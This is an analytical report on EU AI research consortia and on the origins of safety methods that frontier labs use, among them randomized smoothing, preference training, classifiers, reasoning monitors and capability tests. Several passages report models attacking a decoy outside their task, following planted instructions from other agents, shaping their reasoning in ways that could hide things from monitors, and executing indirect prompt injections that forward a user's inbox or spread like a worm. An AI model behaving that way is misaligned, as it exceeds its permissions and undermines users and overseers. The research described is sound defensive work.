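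The technique addresses a weakness of image classifiers: an attacker can make one mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) proved how large a change a classifier can withstand if it votes over many noisy copies of the image.

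Let f be an ordinary classifier and x an image. Random noise ε, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, is added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

Suppose f chooses "stop sign" for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half. Then g will still return "stop sign" for every altered image within a distance R of the original, where

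R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The proof works because noise hides small changes. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d that is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the original and altered images look much alike, so f must treat most of them the same way. The share of votes for "stop sign" falls furthest when f's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change. Even then, it can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R.

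Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and his colleagues estimated it by running f on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculating a lower bound for p that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier correctly classified 49 per cent of the test images with a guarantee of at least R = 0.5. The protected distance is small. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and a change of 0.64 spread evenly across them alters each by less than 0.002.

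ELSA's researchers extended this idea from whole images to single pixels. A self-driving car must distinguish pixels that belong to the road from those that belong to a pedestrian. The usual certificate abstains wherever the noisy votes are too evenly split. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Alaa Anani, Tobias Lorenz and two colleagues, 2024) arranges the classes in a hierarchy. If the votes are divided between "car" and "truck", the method certifies the pixel as "vehicle" instead of abstaining. On four standard datasets, it abstained less often than the best earlier method and certified more information. The research is sound and useful, and a company like Valeo is an obvious user.

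Another paper on ELSA's list, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* by Chenhao Sun and colleagues, criticises the field's preferred metric. A useless classifier can get an arbitrarily high average radius, because very large guarantees on easy images make up for having none on difficult ones. Some reported progress may therefore have come from better results on easy images.

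The size of a frontier model isn't in itself an obstacle to randomized smoothing, because the method needs only the model's outputs. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) combined two large ready-made models, one to remove the noise and one to classify the image. At a distance of 0.5, they raised the certified share of ImageNet images to 71 per cent. Since some of them worked at Google, randomized smoothing reached at least the second level of adoption, use in a lab's research. But the method came from Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch, and it predates ELSA.

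Chatbots are a much harder case. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, and a jailbreak may be an entirely new text, with no original prompt to measure its distance from. A chatbot can also give countless acceptable answers, so it is unclear what the copies should vote on. Even 1,000 runs per question, a hundredth of what Cohen and his colleagues used, would make every answer cost about a thousand times as much.

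Researchers have adapted randomized smoothing to language models, with weaker or narrower guarantees. *SmoothLLM* (Alexander Robey and colleagues, 2023) changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. This stopped most attacks of one automated type, but the formal guarantee depends on an assumption about how fragile such attacks are. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Aounon Kumar and colleagues erased parts of a prompt and ran a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter recognises a harmful request when it appears alone, an attacker can't hide the request by adding text up to a certain length. Certifying a filter is more promising than certifying the chatbot, because a filter has only two possible answers and can be a small model that needs little compute. Randomized smoothing currently offers no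 practical guarantee for the open-ended behaviour of a frontier model.

### TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net

ELSA was smaller and more focused than two older networks, TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net, which began in September 2020 under Horizon 2020 with about €12 million each. Linköping University in Sweden led TAILOR, which aimed to develop the foundations of trustworthy AI by combining machine learning with logical reasoning and optimisation. TAILOR had 54 partners in 20 countries, and about 100 other laboratories joined the wider network, according to its report on CORDIS. Because of the pandemic, TAILOR held no in-person project meetings in its first 18 months.

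CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* lists TAILOR's deliverables, including benchmarks, techniques for agents that learn how to act, and reports on connecting the network's results to AI4EU, a European platform for sharing AI resources. The network also wrote a research roadmap. CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* describes the roadmap's three objectives, one of which was to turn scientific progress into technical requirements that industry would widely adopt. This objective is the closest of the three to adoption by labs, but it isn't evidence that any lab has used TAILOR's methods.

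HumanE-AI-Net, led by the German research centre DFKI, had more than 50 partners and a broader subject. Its researchers wanted AI to work with people instead of replacing them, and CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration* describes its aim as putting human and societal needs at the centre of AI development. The network did much of its work through microprojects, in which a few partners collaborated for some months on one paper, dataset or tool. This is a sensible way to reduce the coordination a large consortium needs, since a small team can start on a new subject without waiting for the others. CORDIS's *Project Results* includes a deliverable on language-model activities, a subject that few applicants would have included in a plan written before 2020.

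HumanE-AI-Net's publications appeared in journals as varied as *Nature Physics*, *Communications in Mathematical Physics* and *Urban Studies*. Many were probably good papers, but a lab engineer looking for safety methods, such as a test for a chatbot, would have to search through a great deal of network theory and social science. The list also has the same problem of credit as ELSA's, since one article in *Nature Communications*, on AI and the United Nations' development goals, came out in January 2020, months before the project began.

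On CORDIS, the network lists a research method for human-centred AI as a core challenge. The method would combine AI, the study of how people use computers, and social science. The network's members had released some datasets as first components. Such work can shape a field for years, but its influence on a particular product is very hard to trace. Neither HumanE-AI-Net nor TAILOR set out to supply methods to frontier labs, so judging them by adoption alone would be unfair. Still, it is fair to conclude that a government wanting safer frontier models would get few from networks designed like these two.

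### The 2024 audit of EU spending on AI

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, examined the Commission's support for AI in *EU Artificial Intelligence Ambition* (2024). The auditors compared results across the research programme and looked more closely at a sample of projects. AI projects led to 0.65 patent applications for every €10 million of EU funding, compared with 0.87 for the programme as a whole. The auditors also found that the Commission did not systematically check whether anyone used the results after a project ended.

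One project in the audit shows why paperwork is a poor substitute for such a check. Its exploitation plan grew from 8 pages to 117 during the project, yet no commercial use followed. A long plan may satisfy a reviewer who has to confirm that the consortium has thought about exploitation, but it doesn't create a customer, and the people who wrote it could have spent the time asking possible users what they needed.

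The patent figures are much weaker evidence. The gap is 25 per cent, but a project of ELSA's size would produce about 0.5 patent applications at the AI rate and 0.65 at the general rate, and neither number is useful for judging a single consortium. The programme also funds fields such as medicine and materials, where companies routinely patent what they discover.

Patents are a particularly poor measure of safety research. European patent law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs as such, although an invention that uses them to solve a technical problem can qualify. More importantly, safety researchers usually want others to copy their work. ELSA's research agenda calls for open source as a way to make AI transparent and accountable, and a benchmark becomes more valuable as more people run it. A patent could slow adoption, because a lab would have to negotiate a licence before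 trying the method. The auditors' ratio therefore counts a patented tool whether or not anyone uses it, and might leave out an unpatented test that every frontier lab used before release.

The auditors' approach has some merit. Patents are public, comparable across thousands of projects and expensive enough that applicants usually expect some benefit. If a consortium promised a commercial product, having no patents, licences or customers would be a bad sign. For safety methods, it would be better to record who has downloaded a tool, who still maintains it and whether it appears in any lab's system card.

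Horizon Europe already has rules that could support such a record. The model grant agreement requires partners to make their best efforts to exploit results for up to four years after the project. If nobody has used a result within a year, they must normally advertise it on the Horizon Results Platform, a public website where researchers look for users and investors. The former partners must do this work when they have no grant left to pay for it. The Commission would learn far more, at little cost, from a short survey two years after each AI project asking for the names of outside users.

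Since the audit, the Commission has concentrated on getting European companies to use AI. Its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 made about €1 billion available for using AI in industry and public services. The strategy responds to the general complaint that European research too rarely leads to products, but it isn't aimed at getting frontier labs to adopt safety methods.

### The estimate of five to six euros for every euro spent

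The Commission's interim evaluation of Horizon Europe gives a far more favourable estimate, that each euro the programme costs society will bring 5 to 6 euros in benefits by 2045. Those costs include spending by applicants and other funders as well as the grants. The evaluation also estimates a gain of up to 11 euros in gross domestic product (GDP) for each euro of EU funding, so the ratio depends heavily on which benefits and costs are counted.

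Nobody has observed these benefits, most of which lie in the future. Economists estimate them by simulating the European economy with and without the programme and calculating the difference. In these models, research spending adds to a stock of knowledge, which after some years raises productivity in the industries that paid for it and, through spillovers, in other industries and countries. Higher productivity then increases output, investment and consumption.

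The method is reasonable for a programme with tens of thousands of participants, because research does raise productivity on average and no one could trace every effect separately. But the estimated benefit depends largely on the economists' assumptions. It rises if they assume that public grants encourage companies to spend more of their own money or that knowledge spreads quickly, and falls if they assume that the same money would have had a high return in national programmes.

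The estimate can't show whether AI safety consortia work, because the simulation starts with spending, not particular discoveries. It would treat a grant for a backdoor detector that a lab builds into training the same as a grant for one that nobody uses. GDP also leaves out most of the benefit of safety methods. If a better test prevents a lab from releasing a dangerous model, the benefit is an avoided accident, and the delay might even reduce measured output for a while. A ratio of 5 or 6 may be a good argument for funding European research in general, but it isn't a reason to prefer consortia to other ways of funding AI safety.

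### Econometric evidence on additionality

Econometric studies better address additionality because they compare participants with similar people or companies that received less support or none. Their findings are moderately encouraging for European research funding, but none of the studies measures safety methods.

Some of the best evidence on companies in consortia comes from Luis Aguiar and Philippe Gagnepain. Their *European Cooperative R&D and Firm Performance* (2017) examined information technology projects in the EU's fifth research programme (1998–2002). Companies that join such projects may already be better managed than others, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of the grant. To address this, Aguiar and Gagnepain used differences in how much money each part of the programme had to distribute, which changed a company's chance of funding for reasons unrelated to its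 quality. Participation led to a large long-term increase in labour productivity but had a much weaker effect on profit margins. Consortia can evidently help their member companies, but frontier labs are rarely members.

*The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri et al., 2022) makes an even cleaner comparison, between applicants that scored just above and just below the funding line for the SME Instrument, a part of Horizon 2020 for small companies. The two groups were nearly identical apart from the money. Grants increased investment and patenting and helped companies raise private capital. However, most went to individual firms, so the study supports public funding of research more than it supports consortia. If anything, it suggests that public funding can have a substantial effect without dozens of organisations working together.

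Evidence on academic researchers is more relevant to ELSA, whose members were mainly universities and institutes. *Funding Incentives, Collaborative Dynamics and Scientific Productivity* (Daniela Defazio, Andy Lockett and Mike Wright, 2009) covers 294 researchers in 39 EU-funded networks over 15 years. Funding was associated with more publications overall. Collaboration within the networks did little for the researchers' productivity during the grant but had a positive effect afterwards. One explanation is that people first formed partnerships to win the money and later kept the ones that worked. This supports the argument that networks have lasting value that a final report can't show, but in AI safety the benefit of a partnership may arrive several model generations after the problem it was meant to solve.

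Jarno Hoekman and colleagues (2013) reached a compatible result in *Acquisition of European Research Funds and Its Effect on International Scientific Collaboration*, which compared European regions' joint participation in EU projects with their later joint publications. Funding increased collaboration most between regions that had worked together little before. ELSA was built on ELLIS, whose members already knew each other well, which suggests it had less to gain from bringing them together than a consortium of strangers would have. A funder that wants new links would do better to connect academic security researchers with people they don't already publish with, including the engineers who test frontier models.

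## Where the safety methods that frontier labs use came from

None of eight well-known safety methods used by frontier labs began in a consortium. Some should have done so if consortia are a good source of such methods. Four began at frontier labs, two at non-profit organisations and one at a university. The eighth, differential privacy, came from researchers at Microsoft and two Israeli academic institutions. However, an EU robotics consortium helped to pay for some of the early research behind the labs' training methods.

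### What the labs disclose

The best recent evidence comes from two system cards published in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1, which also has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The September card is still a fair guide to Anthropic's training, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the new card's training section and earlier versions.

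Both companies describe their tests at length but their training only briefly. Anthropic's card has more than 200 pages, but its section on training data and process fits on one. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in its constitution, a published description of how the model should behave. It also uses crowd workers for "preference selection", which presumably means choosing the better of two answers. OpenAI trains its models on a similar document, the Model Spec.

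OpenAI and Anthropic both use classifiers as filters and test for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning whenever the model uses tools, whether the user is an employee or a customer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring how its staff use its models and on classifiers that block actions inside the company.

### Training on preferences and principles

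Training from human feedback starts with comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question, A and B, and picks the better one. From many such choices the lab trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores until this formula predicts people's choices as well as possible:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores two points higher should win about 88 per cent of the time. The lab then trains the main model to write answers that score well.

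In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, made learning from human comparisons work with neural networks. They tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots, one of which learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour to make. In January 2022, four and a half years after the paper, OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its customers.

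Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so Anthropic had a model do much of the judging. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers against written principles and rewrite them. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human ones in training for harmlessness. Anthropic released the first Claude, trained with this method, three months after the paper.

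Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and they thanked the US Office of Naval Research and several Stanford programmes for support. The idea comes from a short piece of algebra. Ordinary training looks for a model π that earns high scores without moving too far from the starting model π₀, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible π gives each answer y the probability

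π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β × log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so subtracting one score from another cancels it. The formula for people's choices then contains only the two models' probabilities, and the lab can train π on the comparisons directly. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The difference in scores is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 53 per cent chance of being chosen. Further training would raise this chance.

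DPO is simpler than the older procedure and takes less computation, and it spread quickly. Meta used it for its Llama 3 models in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI began offering it to customers for adapting its models, so some versions of OpenAI's models have been trained with a method developed at a university. OpenAI's offering doesn't establish that any frontier lab uses DPO for the models it releases under its own name.

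### Filters, monitors and tools for looking inside a model

Claude Fable 5.1 has a two-stage filter against cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe, a very small program that reads the model's internal activity. It screens all traffic and passes on anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the filter uses both results to determine which ones to block. On most interfaces, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its automated red teamers invented.

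Anthropic modelled Claude Opus 4's jailbreak filters on its own earlier work. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used written rules to generate training examples for filters on both requests and answers. In their automated tests, the filters cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic put such filters on Claude Opus 4 less than four months after the paper appeared.

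Recent models work through hard problems in text before they answer. Monitoring this written reasoning means having a second model read it for signs of cheating or deception. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), but OpenAI had already run an early version on its o1 model in 2024, so the paper's date is not the date the method was invented.

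OpenAI now also uses the same monitor to compare models. In a simulation with 54,218 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI counted 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The method may stop working, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. When OpenAI told the models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1 per cent. OpenAI is investigating replacements, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

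Sparse autoencoders are one way to read that activity. At each step, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, x, in which thousands of concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds x as a sum of patterns, using only a few patterns at a time from a very large stock. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, fᵢ is the strength of pattern i, and λ sets the penalty for using many patterns at once. Many of the resulting patterns correspond to something a person can name, such as a language or a type of error in code.

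Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and other small organisations, and they thanked OpenAI for free use of its models and the cloud company CoreWeave for computing. Anthropic published a similar study a few weeks later, and in 2025 it used sparse autoencoders to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, which counts as the third level of adoption. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders that year because simpler techniques did better on some practical tasks.

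For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal state into a description in ordinary English. A version of Claude used the tool to search suspicious transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. In one case, the model had apparently treated a long emotional support conversation as a graded test, although nobody had mentioned grading. This successor to sparse autoencoders came about three years after they were first used on language models, which is less time than ELSA needed to complete its programme.

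### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The Alignment Research Center, a small American non-profit, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 to see whether the model could copy itself to other computers and obtain money without help. The centre concluded that it could not yet do so. OpenAI published the results in GPT-4's system card, alongside those of tests it had arranged with experts in subjects such as chemistry. The centre's evaluation team later became METR. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote two of the papers that defined this kind of testing, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) and *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

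Labs still run most of these tests themselves, but outsiders write some of the best ones. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8 per cent when SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran the test on it. According to OpenAI, this was the highest score SecureBio had seen. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 credits another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, with contributing to the same test.

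Universities had a larger part in ExploitGym, a set of 869 real software flaws that a model must turn into working attacks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley developed it with colleagues at two other American universities, at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI report results from it.

OpenAI also turned some of the hardest ExploitGym problems into a test of honesty after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which such problems had played a central part. It placed a decoy in the surrounding test system, so that a model could get an answer by attacking something outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. This is about as good as the third level of adoption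 gets, because a lab adapted a public test to a new problem and reported the result for a model it was about to release.

ExploitGym also comes closest to a European success among these examples, because one of the participating institutes belongs to the Max Planck Society, which gets most of its budget from the German federal and state governments. As a permanent research organisation, the society could join an American project without waiting for a call for proposals.

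### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the results of a computation. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A procedure M is differentially private at level ε if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the results of an analysis. The limit is set by a parameter, ε. With ε = 0.1, adding someone's record can raise the probability of any result by at most 11 per cent. Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry of Microsoft, Kobbi Nissim of Ben-Gurion University and Adam Smith of the Weizmann Institute introduced the idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). In 2016, Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google showed how to train neural networks with differential privacy by limiting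 the influence of each training example and adding random noise.

The noise that differential privacy adds in training makes models much worse. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small open language model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. It performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. VaultGemma is far from the frontier, so it is weak evidence that frontier labs have adopted the method.

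This matters for consortia because privacy was one of ELSA's three main subjects. Demand for such research comes from hospitals, banks and public agencies, which have legal reasons to protect individual records and can often accept a weaker model to do so.

### The count

The table lists the first published work that describes each method in roughly the form labs use now. The time for direct preference optimization is measured to OpenAI's service for customers, and the time for differential privacy is measured to VaultGemma. The last column shows the highest level of adoption that public evidence supports.

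| Method | First work | Where it began | Time until use | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | 4.5 years | 4 |
| Written principles | 2022 | Anthropic | 3 months | 4 |
| Direct preference optimization | 2023 | Stanford University | 19 months | 4, in customers' versions |
| Classifiers | 2025 | Anthropic | under 4 months | 4 |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | 2025 | OpenAI | before publication | 4 |
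| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | EleutherAI and other small groups | 2 years | 3 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2023 | Alignment Research Center, with OpenAI | at once | 3 |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | Microsoft and two Israeli institutions | 19 years | 4, in a small model |

Four of the eight methods came from labs, and those four are the most firmly built into training and deployment. Constitutional AI and constitutional classifiers each went from paper to product in less than half the 245 days the European Commission allows between a proposal deadline and a signed grant. The researchers worked at the company that trained and released the model, so they had access to it and didn't have to persuade another organisation to try their idea.

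Methods from outside the labs were most successful when they were tests. A lab can run someone else's test without changing its model, and an outside test is more convincing to the public than one the lab wrote itself. Consortia therefore have a better chance of reaching the third level than the fourth.

### How much weight the count can bear

Eight methods are a small sample. Even if consortia produced 31 per cent of the methods that labs adopt, a random sample of eight would include none from consortia about one time in twenty. The sample also isn't random, because it includes only methods famous enough to have a name, and a lab's own methods become famous more easily.

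Another reason the count is low is that consortia have tried so little. TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and ELSA had about €31 million between them, spread over several years and many subjects, and very little of it went to work on the safety of language models. The labs spend far more and work on little else. The absence of consortium methods therefore shows that consortia haven't been an important source so far, but it is much weaker evidence about what a well-designed one could do.

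The labels can mislead too. OpenAI was still a donor-funded non-profit when its researchers helped to develop training from human feedback. If that method counts as half non-profit, the labs' lead shrinks. Labs also choose what to disclose and whom to cite, and they may keep a method secret so that attackers can't study it. The public record could therefore omit outside contributions, but it could equally omit methods that labs invented themselves.

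Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as earlier work by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag in France. In *APRIL* (2012), a robot demonstrated a behaviour and a person said whether it was better than the best one so far. The program learned from the answers what the person wanted and used this to choose the next demonstration. Akrour's funding came from Symbrion, an EU consortium that built small robots able to join together into larger ones, and from the French national research agency.

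An EU consortium thus helped to pay for a forerunner of training from human feedback, the method that made chatbots usable. Anthropic's written principles and Stanford's direct preference optimization both build on that method, so three of the eight methods descend partly from the consortium's work. But the funding probably made little difference, because Christiano and colleagues would very likely have found enough to build on without Symbrion. They also cited several other groups that had trained programs from human ratings, including one at Oregon State University, and they themselves replaced hand-written descriptions of behaviour with neural networks that could handle much harder tasks.

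Other methods also came from academic research. The probe in Anthropic's cyber filter uses a technique that Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal described in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (2016). Sparse autoencoders go back to a 1996 paper in *Nature* by Bruno Olshausen and David Field at Cornell University, who wanted to explain how the brain processes images. The US National Institute of Mental Health supported their work.

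If each method is credited to the earlier research it built on, five of the eight came from universities and public institutes: human feedback, written principles, direct preference optimization, classifiers and sparse autoencoders. Only the monitoring of written reasoning is still credited to the labs, since it depends on Google's work on getting models to reason in text. Tests for dangerous capabilities are still credited to non-profits, and differential privacy still has mixed origins. Public funding was therefore essential to the field, even though labs did most of the final development.

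This is a good argument for funding basic research broadly and patiently, but a weaker one for funding a consortium that promises safety methods for frontier models within four years, because Symbrion's contribution took ten years to reach OpenAI's customers and did so without anyone planning it.

### What companies publish and what they neglect

Counting papers covers more research than examining eight selected methods. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes papers on the companies' websites and papers whose first author worked at one of the three. Each paper is assigned to the category that fits it best.

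| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | 1% |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

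Almost two thirds of the papers dealt with human feedback or interpretability. Delaney and colleagues explained the pattern partly through three commercial incentives: a company's reputation, the need to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Researchers developed human feedback for safety, but it also made models more helpful, and work that improves products in this way needs little public money.

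These figures omit unpublished research, a serious gap that Delaney and colleagues acknowledged. A company may keep a safety technique secret because the technique also makes models more capable, or because publishing it would help attackers. The researchers therefore considered future incentives as well as past papers, and named three subjects that companies were likely to keep neglecting: deliberately misaligned test models, safety among several AI systems, and safety by design.

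Two years later, this forecast looks mixed. The sample had no papers on controlling models that may be misaligned, but Delaney and colleagues rightly left this subject off their list of those likely to stay neglected. Redwood Research, a non-profit, had set out the approach in *AI Control* (2023), and OpenAI and Anthropic now test whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing.

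Contrary to the forecast, companies also took up safety among several AI systems once their agents began to encounter each other in practice. OpenAI gave its models a web-browsing task in which they could find a simulated message board with instructions from other agents to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none. A funder who had started a four-year project on the subject in 2024, expecting no competition from the labs, would already have faced some.

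Safety by design means building systems to be safe from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs about their behaviour. ELSA's work on certificates is close to this, and the frontier AI topic that opened in November 2026 uses the same phrase, though perhaps more loosely. Europe may therefore be paying for research that companies would not do themselves, which is what additionality requires.

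The reasons companies neglect a subject can also lead them to ignore research on it. If safety by design brings no commercial benefit and no law requires it, a lab has little reason to adopt a method just because someone else paid for it. By contrast, labs would readily use an improvement to human feedback, but they might well have found it themselves. The best subjects for public funding are those where a lab would use a method if it existed but has no strong reason to develop it. Tests such as VCT and ExploitGym fit this description fairly well.

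Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared companies with universities over a longer period, from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI. Authors at six leading American universities wrote 795 of them, and authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote 383.

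The universities published about twice as many safety papers, but other researchers cited the companies' work far more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had many more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues found a similar gap for generative AI research overall. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By that count, the companies had 119,845 citations for 1,527 papers, or about 78 per paper, and the universities had 78,858 for 3,578, or about 22 per paper.

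Citations by other researchers don't measure use by labs, and company papers may be cited more because the companies own the models that researchers study. The sample also contains no European university, so it can't show how consortium members compare. But if six of the strongest American universities struggle to match the companies' influence, a European network with less computing power and no access to the models is unlikely to match it by publishing more papers.

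Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in what companies study. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects of AI in the real world, such as medical advice, finance, persuasion and misinformation. They found that only the universities were still publishing research on ethics and bias. Yet Anthropic still tests Claude with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which researchers at New York University developed. A company can thus still find an outside test useful after it stops researching the subject itself.

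The main obstacle to research on real-world use is that companies hold the records of how people use their models, and outsiders see very little of them. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving independent researchers structured access. A consortium of hospitals, banks and universities could avoid part of the problem by studying its own members' use of AI, with records that no frontier lab has. The results would be most useful to other hospitals and banks, but a lab could also use them to build a test.

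## Research on prompt injection, followed from grant to lab

ELSA helped fund the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, which has since become one of the main security problems for AI agents. It also supported a public competition on a related attack. Some of the same people created AgentDojo, the test that a frontier lab later used on its released models, but they credited two Swiss funders, not ELSA.

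A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, and anything it has fetched, such as a web page or an email, as one stream of text. Current models have no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material they should only read. In a direct prompt injection, the user types something that overrides the developer's rules. In an indirect one, a third party plants an instruction in a page or message that someone's assistant may later read. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise their email when one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model follows it, the stranger gets the inbox, although the user did nothing unusual.

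### The first demonstrations

Until early 2023, most research on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker could be anyone whose text the model might read. The six researchers worked at CISPA, Saarland University and a German security firm, sequire technology. One of them was Mario Fritz, ELSA's coordinator. They first posted the paper in February 2023, less than six months after ELSA began and less than three months after ChatGPT's release.

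The team built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models and gave it tools to search the web, handle email, look up contacts and keep notes. The tools returned only prepared content, so the assistant couldn't affect any real system. The researchers also tested two real products, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant Bing Chat and the code-suggestion tool GitHub Copilot. To test Bing Chat, they hid instructions in web pages on their own computers and opened the pages in a browser that let the assistant read them.

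Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar instructions when they came from a web page. It often kept following them for the rest of the conversation. The mock email assistant followed a message's instruction to send the same message to every contact, which is how a computer worm spreads. The attack on Copilot was much less reliable and worked poorly inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six groups: theft of information, fraud, malware, intrusion, manipulated answers and disruption of the service.

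These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rates. They showed that the weakness existed in a widely used product, but a lab couldn't rerun them to check whether its new model was safer than the last one. The team reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft. It was pessimistic about an obvious defence, using a second model to remove instructions from incoming text, because a model capable enough to recognise a disguised instruction might also obey it, and a simpler model might miss it.

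### The 2024 competition

Angelov's slides list a capture-the-flag competition among ELSA's scientific results. Researchers at ETH Zurich, CISPA and Microsoft ran it for a 2024 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results. The "flag" was a six-character secret in the developer's instructions to a chatbot. The attacker was the user, so the competition tested direct injection.

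In the first phase, teams built defences for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A defence could include extra instructions to the model, a short program that edited its answers, and a second language model that checked them. The organisers rejected defences that made the chatbot useless for ordinary questions, because a chatbot could protect a secret simply by refusing every request. They accepted 44 of the 72 entries.

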